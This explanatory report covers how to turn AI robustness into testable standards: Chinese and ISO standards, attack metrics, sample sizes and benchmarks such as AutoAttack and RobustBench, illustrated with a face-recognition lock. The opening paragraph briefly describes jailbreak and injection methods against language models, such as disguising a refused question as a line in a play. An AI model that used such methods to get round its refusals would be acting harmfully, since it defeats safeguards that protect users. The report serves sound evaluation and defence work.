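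A model can pass a content test and fail an attack test. In a content test, the assessor asks a fixed set of questions and judges the answers. In an attack test, someone keeps rewording a refused question, or hides instructions in a document, to try to make the model comply. A model can refuse every question in the set and still answer one of them when someone disguises it as a line in a play. A high refusal rate therefore shows that the developer has trained the model to recognise certain subjects, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

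Outsiders cannot always check what the standards contain. CSET found that the Chinese authorities often delay publishing new generative AI standards for months. In April 2025 they finalised the basic requirements and two standards on data labelling and training data. They published the basic requirements two months later, but by 19 December CSET had still not found a public copy of the final text of either of the other two.

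### Which standards are binding

Most of China's AI security standards are recommended. By January 2025, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security and no mandatory ones, according to SESEC (2025). TC260 was also working on six more recommended standards and one mandatory one. The only mandatory project SESEC had listed a month earlier concerned labels for AI-generated content, which do not make a model harder to attack.

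In the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), China's industry ministry (MIIT) and three other government bodies called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026. They put methods for evaluating robustness under governance, alongside ethics and traceability, rather than under model security. TC260's plan for AI security, which SESEC described in December 2024, contained 43 current and proposed projects.

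A recommended standard can still be hard to avoid. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. SESEC links GB/T 42888 to the assessment, and the basic requirements for generative AI to registration. It expects standards written to support these rules to become compulsory. China Briefing, a business information service, writes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge compliance with binding laws. It reports that providers had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025, and that consultants charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with each registration. The generative AI rules do not put this pressure on makers of face-recognition locks.

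China is preparing mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems and AI agents. The industry ministry has finished the text for driving systems and proposed that it take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). It covers technical requirements and ways to check them, including inspection of the maker's safety records and confirmation tests. In July 2026 SAC commissioned the standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Yi Xin (宜欣, 2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that it will apply to agents offered to the public. The drafters, led by China Mobile and two technical institutes, are to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. The standard is also meant to provide a legal basis for market access.

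On 15 July 2026, TC260 also released a draft recommended standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, to decide which ones need the strictest treatment. Developers and operators would describe an application by where it is used, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then place it in one of five levels, from low to extraordinarily major, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. China Briefing writes that the overall level follows the highest and strictest applicable standard, so a low risk in one area could not offset a serious risk in another, whereas it can in the Sichuan association's average.

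China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on National Standard* both give the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but the year is probably a mistake for 2026. USITO's *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026) reports that TC260 allowed 60 days for comments on a batch of drafts released on 26 August 2026, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026.

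The draft's levels measure danger, while the Sichuan standard's measure resistance to attack. A regulator could connect the two by requiring, for example, that any application in the "major" level keep the attack success rate below 5 per cent. For a face-recognition lock, such a rule would mean little unless the test specified how far the attacker may alter a face. China Briefing expects regulators to attach sector-specific requirements to the draft's levels, and perhaps binding obligations later.

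## How can resistance to attack be turned into a number?

ETSI's requirement that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is not measurable until drafters state what must stay the same and under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for the AI Act, calling the two parts "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is simple to state for the face-recognition lock, which must keep rejecting strangers. The second takes more work because drafters must describe every change the attacker may make to the image.

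### Which changes the attacker may make

A tester starts with an ordinary input x, such as a photograph of a stranger, and chooses a rule D for measuring how far an altered version x′ is from it. The attacker may use any altered version within a distance epsilon:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : D(x, x′) ≤ ε}

Epsilon is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker is allowed to make to an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the correct answer, so the model's answer should not change either.

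Most researchers measure distance in one of two ways. A grey digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, running from 0 for black to 255 for white. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one number. For the L2 distance, the tester squares every change, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a picture has four pixels, each with the value 100:

| Altered picture | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
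|---|---|---|
| 103, 103, 103, 103 | 3 | √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6 |
| 106, 100, 100, 100 | 6 | √36 = 6 |

An L-infinity budget of 3 allows the first picture and rules out the second, while an L2 budget of 6 allows both. An L-infinity budget therefore suits an attacker who changes the whole picture slightly, and an L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image models, uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and 4/255 for larger ones. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255, so 8/255 means eight shades. The L2 budget for the smaller photographs is 0.5. Each of these photographs consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker could use the whole L2 budget to change one number by 127 shades or every number by about two.

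Neither distance accounts for changes that people hardly notice or easily ignore. A sticker or a pair of printed spectacles alters a small area so much that the change far exceeds an L-infinity budget of eight shades. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge onto neighbouring pixels, so the pixel values change greatly although the face is plainly the same. Text has no shades to alter, but an attacker can swap a letter, replace a word or reword the sentence. Tamponi and colleagues point out that each kind of change needs its own test.

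Passing a test with a small budget for pixel changes is therefore weak evidence that the lock would resist a burglar in spectacles. A failure is more informative. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Drafters also don't have to limit the changes by distance. Croce and colleagues define an attack relative to any set of permitted changes, so the set for the lock could be all images that differ from the original only in the pixels under a spectacle frame.

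### What the tester counts

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. If f(x) is the model's answer and y the right one, then for n test images:

robust accuracy = (number of images with f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)) ÷ n

The unaltered image is itself in the set, so an image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure.

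The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack then changes its answer on 200 of those 900. Robust accuracy, the share of all photographs that the model still recognises correctly under attack, is 700 out of 1,000, or 70 per cent. The attack success rate is 200 out of 900, or 22 per cent, but a tester who also counted the 100 photographs that the model had already got wrong would report 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers differ on whether to count such photographs, so a standard has to specify which method to use.

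Both figures also depend on epsilon, which the Sichuan association's standard leaves open.

The tester can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest successful change to each image:

smallest successful change = the minimum of D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

If the smallest successful changes to three photographs are 2, 5 and 11 shades, two of the three survive a budget of 4 and one survives a budget of 8. If reports plot the attack's success rate against the budget, the drafters don't have to agree on a single budget. The plot also helps reveal faulty tests, because the success rate should reach 100 per cent when the budget is large enough.

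An average can hide the photographs that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this objection to statements such as "90% robust accuracy" at a budget of 4/255, and proposes audits that look for the inputs on which a defence fails soonest. The objection is serious for a lock that recognises faces, because a resident whose face is unusually easy to imitate can be poorly protected even when the average is high.

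Ordinary robust accuracy also treats all errors alike, but letting a stranger into the house is worse than rejecting a resident, who can still type a code. The tester should count only admitted strangers as successful attacks, and report rejected residents separately so that a maker cannot pass with a lock that rejects everybody.

### Why a stronger attack can only lower the score

The definition of robust accuracy covers every permitted change, and nobody can try them all. According to Croce and colleagues, computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

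The usual attack is projected gradient descent. As in the Sichuan association's white-box test, the tester uses the gradient to change the pixels in ways that increase the model's error. The tester does this in small steps, often a thousand or more, and after each step brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit.

An image that fools the model proves that the model is not robust for that photograph, but if the search finds no such image, the model may be robust there or the search may have been too weak. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Adding a stronger attack can lower the score but cannot raise it, provided the tester counts a photograph as failed if any attack succeeds on it, rather than replacing one attack's average with another's.

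How far the bound lies above the true value depends on how much effort goes into the attack. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that their attack on an undefended model succeeded within three steps for half the images, but that some images need thousands. They also found that the search often starts to repeat itself, and that stopping at the first repetition saved up to 96 per cent of the steps without changing the result. A repetition shows that this particular search will never succeed, but a different search might still succeed on the same image.

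A standard can at least require evidence that the attack was run properly. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and that an attack with full knowledge of the model succeeds more often than random noise. If either check fails, the score reflects a fault in the test.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the international series on neural-network robustness, an overview (ISO, 2021), makes these measurements part of a six-step procedure. The organisation states its robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets the results and decides whether it has met the goals. If it has not, it returns to whichever earlier step was deficient.

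ISO sorts the methods into three families. With statistical methods, a tester measures performance on a dataset, for example by attacking 1,000 photographs and counting the errors. With formal methods, which ISO (2023) covers in Part 2, the tester tries to prove that no change within a given range alters the answer. Empirical methods include expert judgement and field trials, such as fitting the lock to a real front door and watching volunteers try to fool it. Each family covers only some aspects of robustness, so ISO expects testers to combine them.

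Part 1 also warns against vague goals. ISO gives the example of a network that must cope with inputs unlike its training data, which a model could do fully or not at all, depending on the input. ISO's improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. To test this goal, a laboratory would still need a limit on how dissimilar the inputs may be and a result that counts as success.

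Part 3 deals with statistical methods, and its draft, which ISO (2025) dated 8 December 2025, is firmer about procedure. Before choosing a method, the organisation must document where the system will be used and whether the test concerns conditions inside or outside that domain. For some methods it must also specify how the system should respond to a change. The draft then offers five approaches:

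| Approach | What the tester measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of accuracy between normal and disturbed data | Compare with a threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases that fail under a chosen change | Compare with a threshold |
| Reliability engineering | Estimated probability of a failure | Compare with a critical probability |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters the answer | Compare models with each other |
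| Curvature | How simple or curved the pattern of the model's outputs is | Compare models with each other |

The organisation must set and justify its thresholds before the assessment. It must test each disturbance separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations, and compare the result in each part of the domain with that part's threshold. ISO also recommends retesting when a model moves to hardware with different numerical precision, which might happen when the lock's model moves from the supplier's server to a small chip. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect fresh data and repeat the check.

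The draft sets no thresholds and no minimum number of test cases. Its section on deliberate attacks is two sentences long. In it, ISO proposes measuring the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and names some methods that testers can use, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a single-step attack. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that the method's inventors never meant it as a strong test and that many defences stop it almost completely. A laboratory could follow the draft by running only this attack and report a score that overstates the model's resistance.

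ISO still lists ISO/IEC 24029-3 as under development. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), the British version for public comment, appeared on 2 February 2026, and voting closed on 28 April, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. Tamponi and colleagues had doubted that one general document could supply enough detail for every use, and the draft supports their doubt. They propose keeping general standards for principles and vocabulary and writing separate ones for particular uses, so that a figure for a door lock need not also suit a medical scanner.

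### How many attempts are enough

Whoever writes that separate standard has to choose a sample size. Suppose the true success rate of an attack is p and each attempt is independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the laboratory wants to rule out a rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it needs enough attempts to push that chance below 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

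Showing with 95 per cent confidence that attacks succeed less than 5 per cent of the time takes 59 attempts with no successes, a figure that Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives as a common rule in product testing. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299, as Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. As an approximation, if none of n attempts succeeds, the rate is below 3/n at the same confidence level. Rarer failures take many more runs, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number needed to rule out a rate of one in a billion at about three billion.

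Good products can also fail under the same arithmetic. A lock that the attack opens 1 per cent of the time is well inside a 5 per cent limit, yet it has about a 45 per cent chance of opening at least once in 59 attempts. A standard could allow one success, but the laboratory would then need 93 attempts for the same confidence. The laboratory also has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because if it can keep adding attempts until the results look right, it can eventually pass a bad lock.

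For larger rates, testers report a margin of error. With a robust accuracy of 70 per cent on 1,000 images it is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) = 0.028

The result is 70 per cent, plus or minus 2.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. If laboratories test two models on separate sets of 1,000 images, a two-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Products close to the limit need the most testing. The formula for small failure rates in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives about 290 attempts to show that a lock with a measured failure rate of 3 per cent is below a limit of 5 per cent, and about 1,540 if the measured rate is 4 per cent. The amount of testing also grows rapidly near the threshold in *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that learns by trial and error.

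All these figures assume independent attempts. If 12 volunteers each try the lock 25 times, each volunteer's results will be correlated, because a face that fails to open the lock once will probably fail again. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per group (here, 25 per volunteer) and ρ is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is then roughly 3.4 per cent instead of 1. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide rather than an exact bound.

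### An attacker does not choose at random

Sampling arithmetic works for the choice of photographs if the laboratory draws them at random from the population it cares about, but not for the choice of changes to each photograph, because an attacker searches for the one change that succeeds.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures how often random changes miss weaknesses that a deliberate attack finds. The researchers trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, in small colour photographs. A deliberate attack could fool the typical network on about 90 per cent of the test images. The researchers then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those vulnerable images, up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack. Only 0.17 per cent of the images fooled the network even once.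 With random changes up to ten times the size of the attack, about 41 per cent did.

For one of the images that survived, a tester could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.15 per cent of such random changes fool the model (3 divided by 2,000 is 0.0015). An attacker could still fool the model on that image with a change half as large.

Random noise must be much larger than a deliberate change to alter a model's answer, because an image has many pixels. Noise changes each pixel in an arbitrary direction, so most of the effects on the answer cancel out. An attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for a simple class of models, the noise must be larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, that factor is about 100.

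A requirement must therefore state which property it concerns. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) separates adversarial robustness, which means that no harmful change exists within the budget, from probabilistic robustness, which means that harmful changes are rare. A maker can improve the second without improving the first. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier researchers who trained models on random disturbances made harmful changes rarer but left resistance to the worst case near zero. Probabilistic robustness may be the right target for random disturbances such as rain on the camera, but not for deliberate attacks such as a burglar's.

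The margin of error on a robust accuracy score accounts for chance in the choice of photographs, but not for a weak attack. A weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and nobody can calculate by how much from the results. If a model scores 70 per cent, plus or minus 2.8 points, its true robust accuracy could be 68 per cent or even zero.

Testers can partly gauge the strength of their attack by trying it on a model they know to be weak. Kaur recommends this control and shows why it matters. Suppose a team can open 90 per cent of weak locks and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the team fails to open a new lock, that single result favours "sound" over "weak" by nine to one. If the team could also open 85 per cent of sound locks, its failure would favour "sound" by only 1.5 to one. An attack with a high success rate is a good test only if it also separates good products from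 bad ones.

### A testable requirement for the door lock

A vague requirement for the lock might read: "The lock shall withstand adversarial attacks on its face recognition." A testable version, with illustrative figures, could read as follows:

> The lock shall not open for a stranger who wears printed glasses. The attacker knows the model's parameters, has an identical lock to practise on and may spend two working days designing each pair. The frames may cover up to 10 per cent of the face. The laboratory shall recruit 59 strangers, enrol a different resident for each, and confirm that the lock rejects each stranger without the glasses. Each stranger then has ten tries wearing them. The lock passes if it opens for none of the 59. The result is valid only if the same attack opens a reference lock with a known weakness.

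The budget here is an area of the face rather than a distance in shades, because a budget in shades would exclude the spectacles. The metric is the share of strangers who get in, not the share of tries that succeed. If each try had an independent 5 per cent chance, a stranger with ten tries would get in about 40 per cent of the time, so a 5 per cent limit per try would be much weaker than it looks. Counting people also deals with the correlation between one person's tries. Kaur applies the same rule to human testers who adjust each attempt based on the last, counting their whole campaign as one trial.

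If a lock passes, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such strangers would get in using spectacles of this quality. This assumes the 59 trials are independent, which they are not if one team designs every pair and overlooks the same trick each time. Splitting the work between several teams would help.

Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 strangers and 598 working days of design, compared with 118 days for the original test. A laboratory that cannot spare that much time would do better to keep 59 well-designed pairs of spectacles than to make 299 in a hurry, because a larger sample cannot make up for spectacles that would not fool even a weak lock.

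## Which robustness benchmarks for image models could a standard adopt?

A standard for image models could adopt AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is a public set of four attacks that researchers have used since 2020. RobustBench, the public ranking built on it, adds fixed photographs, fixed limits on how much an attack may change them, and a way to correct scores that turn out to be too high. Researchers made both to compare defences, so a laboratory testing a door lock would have to replace the photographs and part of the attack. Two newer tools, AttackBench and Auto-ART, are better suited to checking a tester's software and organising results.

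### How an attack follows the gradient

An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate together how a small change to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph would affect the model's output. These effects make up the gradient, which the attacker calculates by running the picture forwards through the network and then working backwards through its layers. Learning the same effects takes thousands of queries if the attacker can only query the model.

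Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this calculation. For an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each number, the update rule is:

x(k+1) = P( x(k) + η · sign(∇L(x(k))) )

Here x(k) is the picture after k steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down. The step size η is the number of shades each value moves, and P is the projection back to the budget.

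Suppose the budget is 8 shades, the step is 3 and one value starts at 100. If raising it increases the loss at every step, it moves to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each up or down. For a face-recognition lock, the attacker would raise the match score instead of the loss.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training uses the same attack to harden a model. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training pictures. In adversarial training, the developer lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

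minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x, ε) ]

Developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each one with a few steps of PGD against the current model.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated model.

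*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four models whose developers had trained them using three attack steps, with image changes limited to four shades. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adding three roughly quadruples the computation needed for training.

### Defences that hid their gradients

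An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is useless, even when the model is easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it made many early defences look strong. Some developers rounded the input to a few levels, so that a tiny change usually had no effect and the gradient was zero. Others added randomness, which made the gradient unreliable, or ran an optimisation inside the model, so that calculating the gradient required a great deal of computation.

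Overconfidence can also mask a model's gradient. Suppose a model scores the right class 2 points above the only alternative, which gives the right class a probability of 88 per cent. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, and PGD does not change the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model with this fault. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely worked until they divided the scores by a constant.

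Adaptive attacks, which testers design against a specific defence, exposed many of these failures. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026). One of their techniques kept the defence in place when running the model forwards, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

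Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. By then, many developers knew that they should attack their own defences adaptively, and Croce and colleagues note that several had tried, but with attacks that were too weak.

This problem still occurs. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) found that an early version of a new defence appeared robust only because one step hid the gradient. Wang redesigned the defence and tested the new version with attacks through two stand-in models that had usable gradients, and with an attack that needs no gradient. Most laboratories could not test every product this way, because it takes a specialist who understands the particular defence.

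### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a tester could get a reliable result without tuning anything. It runs four attacks:

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size, using the usual training loss | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class |
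| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without a gradient | 5,000 queries |

APGD adjusts its step size automatically because choosing a poor fixed step is a common mistake with PGD. With a fixed step, PGD may overshoot the best point or stop improving early, and the right size differs between models. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best picture so far.

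The second loss deals with overconfident models. If z(y) is the score of the right class and z(1), z(2) and z(3) are the three highest scores in order, the basic version is:

DLR = −( z(y) − highest score of any other class ) ÷ ( z(1) − z(3) )

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss stays the same and the gradient doesn't vanish. Square Attack uses no gradient, so it guards against other kinds of gradient masking. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

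Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Talluri later cited an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

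### RobustBench and its scores

RobustBench ranks models on three public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frogs and lorries, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. Both use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. RobustBench uses the budgets described earlier and assumes that the attacker knows the model completely.

Croce and colleagues admit a model to their benchmark only if it has usable gradients, gives the same output every time and runs no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude the main kinds of defence that mask gradients. Its developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, so the organisers can run the test themselves. The organisers may list a model temporarily without this check but mark the score as unverified.

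Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, according to RobustBench's website, so the organisers invite outsiders to submit them. The ranking shows each model's AutoAttack score beside the lowest score anyone has demonstrated. The software also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, which suggests that the gradient was misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model whose developers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 per cent, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4 per cent.

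The score tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the software contain no entries newer than 2024. The leaders under L-infinity attack, and the undefended models listed with them, are:

| Photographs and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best defended model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.00% |
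| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best defended model (paper from December 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended model | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The undefended models fail on every picture, which is strong evidence that defences matter. But even the best defended model fails on more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Progress has been gradual, from a best result of 66.56 per cent in 2021 to 73.71 per cent for the CIFAR-10 leader. In June 2026 Wang reported 76.4 per cent for the leader with an added defence, but used a different attack procedure, under which the leader alone scored 74.1 per cent.

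A standard must specify which score counts, because the choice can change the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the second-placed CIFAR-10 model an AutoAttack score of 75.28 per cent, which would put it first. The software's tables list it at 73.10 per cent, behind the leader, so a maker who relied on AutoAttack alone would have chosen the wrong model. The lower score probably reflects a stronger attack, since these tables show the lowest score demonstrated for other models.

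The table also understates how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The defended ImageNet model has higher clean accuracy than the undefended one only because it uses a newer and larger type of network. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended model of the same type where one existed. On average, the robust models lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For a lock, such a loss could mean turning away more residents in ordinary use, so a standard that sets a minimum robust accuracy also needs a minimum clean accuracy.

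### AttackBench and faulty attack software

Two laboratories can run an attack with the same name and get very different results because their software differs. AttackBench measures these differences by ranking attack software instead of models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The benchmark gives every attack the same query budget, which counts both forward and backward passes through the network. For each attack, it plots the model's robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change to the image. A combined curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between its own curve and the combined curve, and is 100 per cent if the two coincide. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality over all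 the networks.

On CIFAR-10, APGD, the search method behind half of AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in the AdvLib library but only 26 per cent in ART, another widely used library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. They also found software that crashed or mishandled class labels.

This is a serious problem for conformity testing, because the faulty version makes every product look safer. A standard that requires only testing with APGD would favor the laboratory with the worse software. The standard should specify the exact version of the code, or require each laboratory to show that its own version performs equally well.

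However, AttackBench measures optimality relative to the attacks it compares, so an attack can score 100 per cent and still miss weaknesses that the other 101 also miss. The benchmark can therefore show that a laboratory's software is worse than the alternatives, but not that the best available attack is good enough.

### Auto-ART

Auto-ART, which Talluri released in April 2026, automates a whole assessment. It first runs a quick check for gradient masking and another that estimates robustness from how well the model separates the classes internally. It then attacks the model with several kinds of change, including changes measured by L1, L2 and L-infinity distance and spatial changes such as rotation, and reports the average and worst results. It then compares the results with thresholds and writes a report.

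The report links each result to one or more of seven documents, including Article 15 of the AI Act, ETSI's EN 304 223, the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Talluri cites the masking check and the worst-case result as evidence for Article 15, for example. These links can save an auditor time, but they cannot establish conformity, because neither Article 15 nor EN 304 223 names a specific attack or sets a threshold. The links also need updating. Talluri gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the EU moved that date in July.

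The evidence for the quick checks is weak. Talluri reports that the robustness estimate ranked ten RobustBench models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack while running about 30 times faster. But three of the ten AutoAttack scores in that comparison differ from RobustBench's own tables. For instance, Talluri gives one model a score of 71.07 per cent, while RobustBench lists 63.35. Talluri also used the same ten models to choose the estimate's cut-off points.

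Auto-ART's check for gradient masking has a more basic flaw. Its main signal treats a large average gradient as a warning, so a model whose gradient has vanished, like the one Croce and Hein found, would score close to zero and pass on that signal. The check has two further signals, but it flags masking only when at least two of the three agree. Talluri reports that the combined check caught 92 per cent of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but did not test it on models outside CIFAR-10.

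### How the candidates compare

| Question for a drafter | AutoAttack with RobustBench | AttackBench | Auto-ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threat model explicit? | Yes: full knowledge and fixed budgets | Yes: full knowledge and fixed queries, with changes of many sizes | Partly: the user can configure the budgets |
| Is the code public and fixed? | Public, with numbered releases | Public ranking that changes as attacks arrive | Public, but new and little tested |
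| Is the result repeatable? | Largely, if the pictures are also fixed | Largely, for a fixed set of attacks | Uncertain, because the choice of attacks depends on earlier results |
| Is the cost bearable? | Yes, minutes to hours per model | High at first, low for each added attack | Yes, minutes per model |
| Do the data resemble a lock's? | No | No | No |
| Can the attack keep up? | Partly, through outside attacks | Yes, for ranking attacks | Partly, if somebody adds new attacks |

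Computing time is not an obstacle. Talluri timed a full AutoAttack run at about 90 minutes for a large network and 18 minutes for a small one, on a single high-end graphics processor. Auto-ART took 14 and 3 minutes, but it runs fewer attacks for each distance, so its results are not equivalent. Both take far less time than the printed spectacles, which require two working days per pair.

For results to be repeatable, a standard has to fix the test pictures and how the laboratory resizes them, as well as the attack, even when the attack is "parameter-free" like AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues used an ImageNet model that has 62.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 pictures. RobustBench, which uses 5,000 ImageNet pictures, lists the same model at 59.56 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error for 1,000 pictures, about three points either way, but it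 could decide whether a product passes a limit of 60 per cent.

Keeping the attack current is the hardest of these requirements. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool, six years after its release. Using the same tool keeps old and new scores comparable, but it also gives developers time to build defences that happen to stop AutoAttack's four attacks. RobustBench's organisers depend on volunteers to find such defences, and nobody is obliged to examine a commercial lock in the same way. A standard could require a specialist to carry out an adaptive attack whenever a product fails RobustBench's admission rules or triggers the Square Attack warning.

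### Do the scores predict resistance to other attacks?

A high score is good evidence that a model resists the kind of change used in the test, and weaker evidence that it resists other kinds. When Talluri attacked ten RobustBench models under several distances, their worst result was on average 23.5 points below their L-infinity result. The size of this gap depends on the budgets, since a larger L1 budget would make the L1 result worse. It is still plausible that the models do worse under other distances, because their developers trained them mainly against L-infinity changes. Talluri also cites a study of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. This is possible because attacks steer the model away from the right answer, whereas a random guess is sometimes correct.

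Robust models can even do worse than undefended ones under natural conditions. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, and three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Adversarial training did help on average over many kinds of disturbance, so fog is an exception, but it matters for an outdoor lock.

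Robust accuracy scores are weak evidence about privacy. Croce and colleagues tried to identify which pictures had been in each model's training data, and their success did not correlate strongly with robust accuracy. So a lock maker cannot use a good AutoAttack result as evidence that the model protects residents' photographs.

Reznik and colleagues tested robust models on pictures made without a pixel budget. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, one labelling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 85 per cent of the time, while each of the four models predicted it about half the time.

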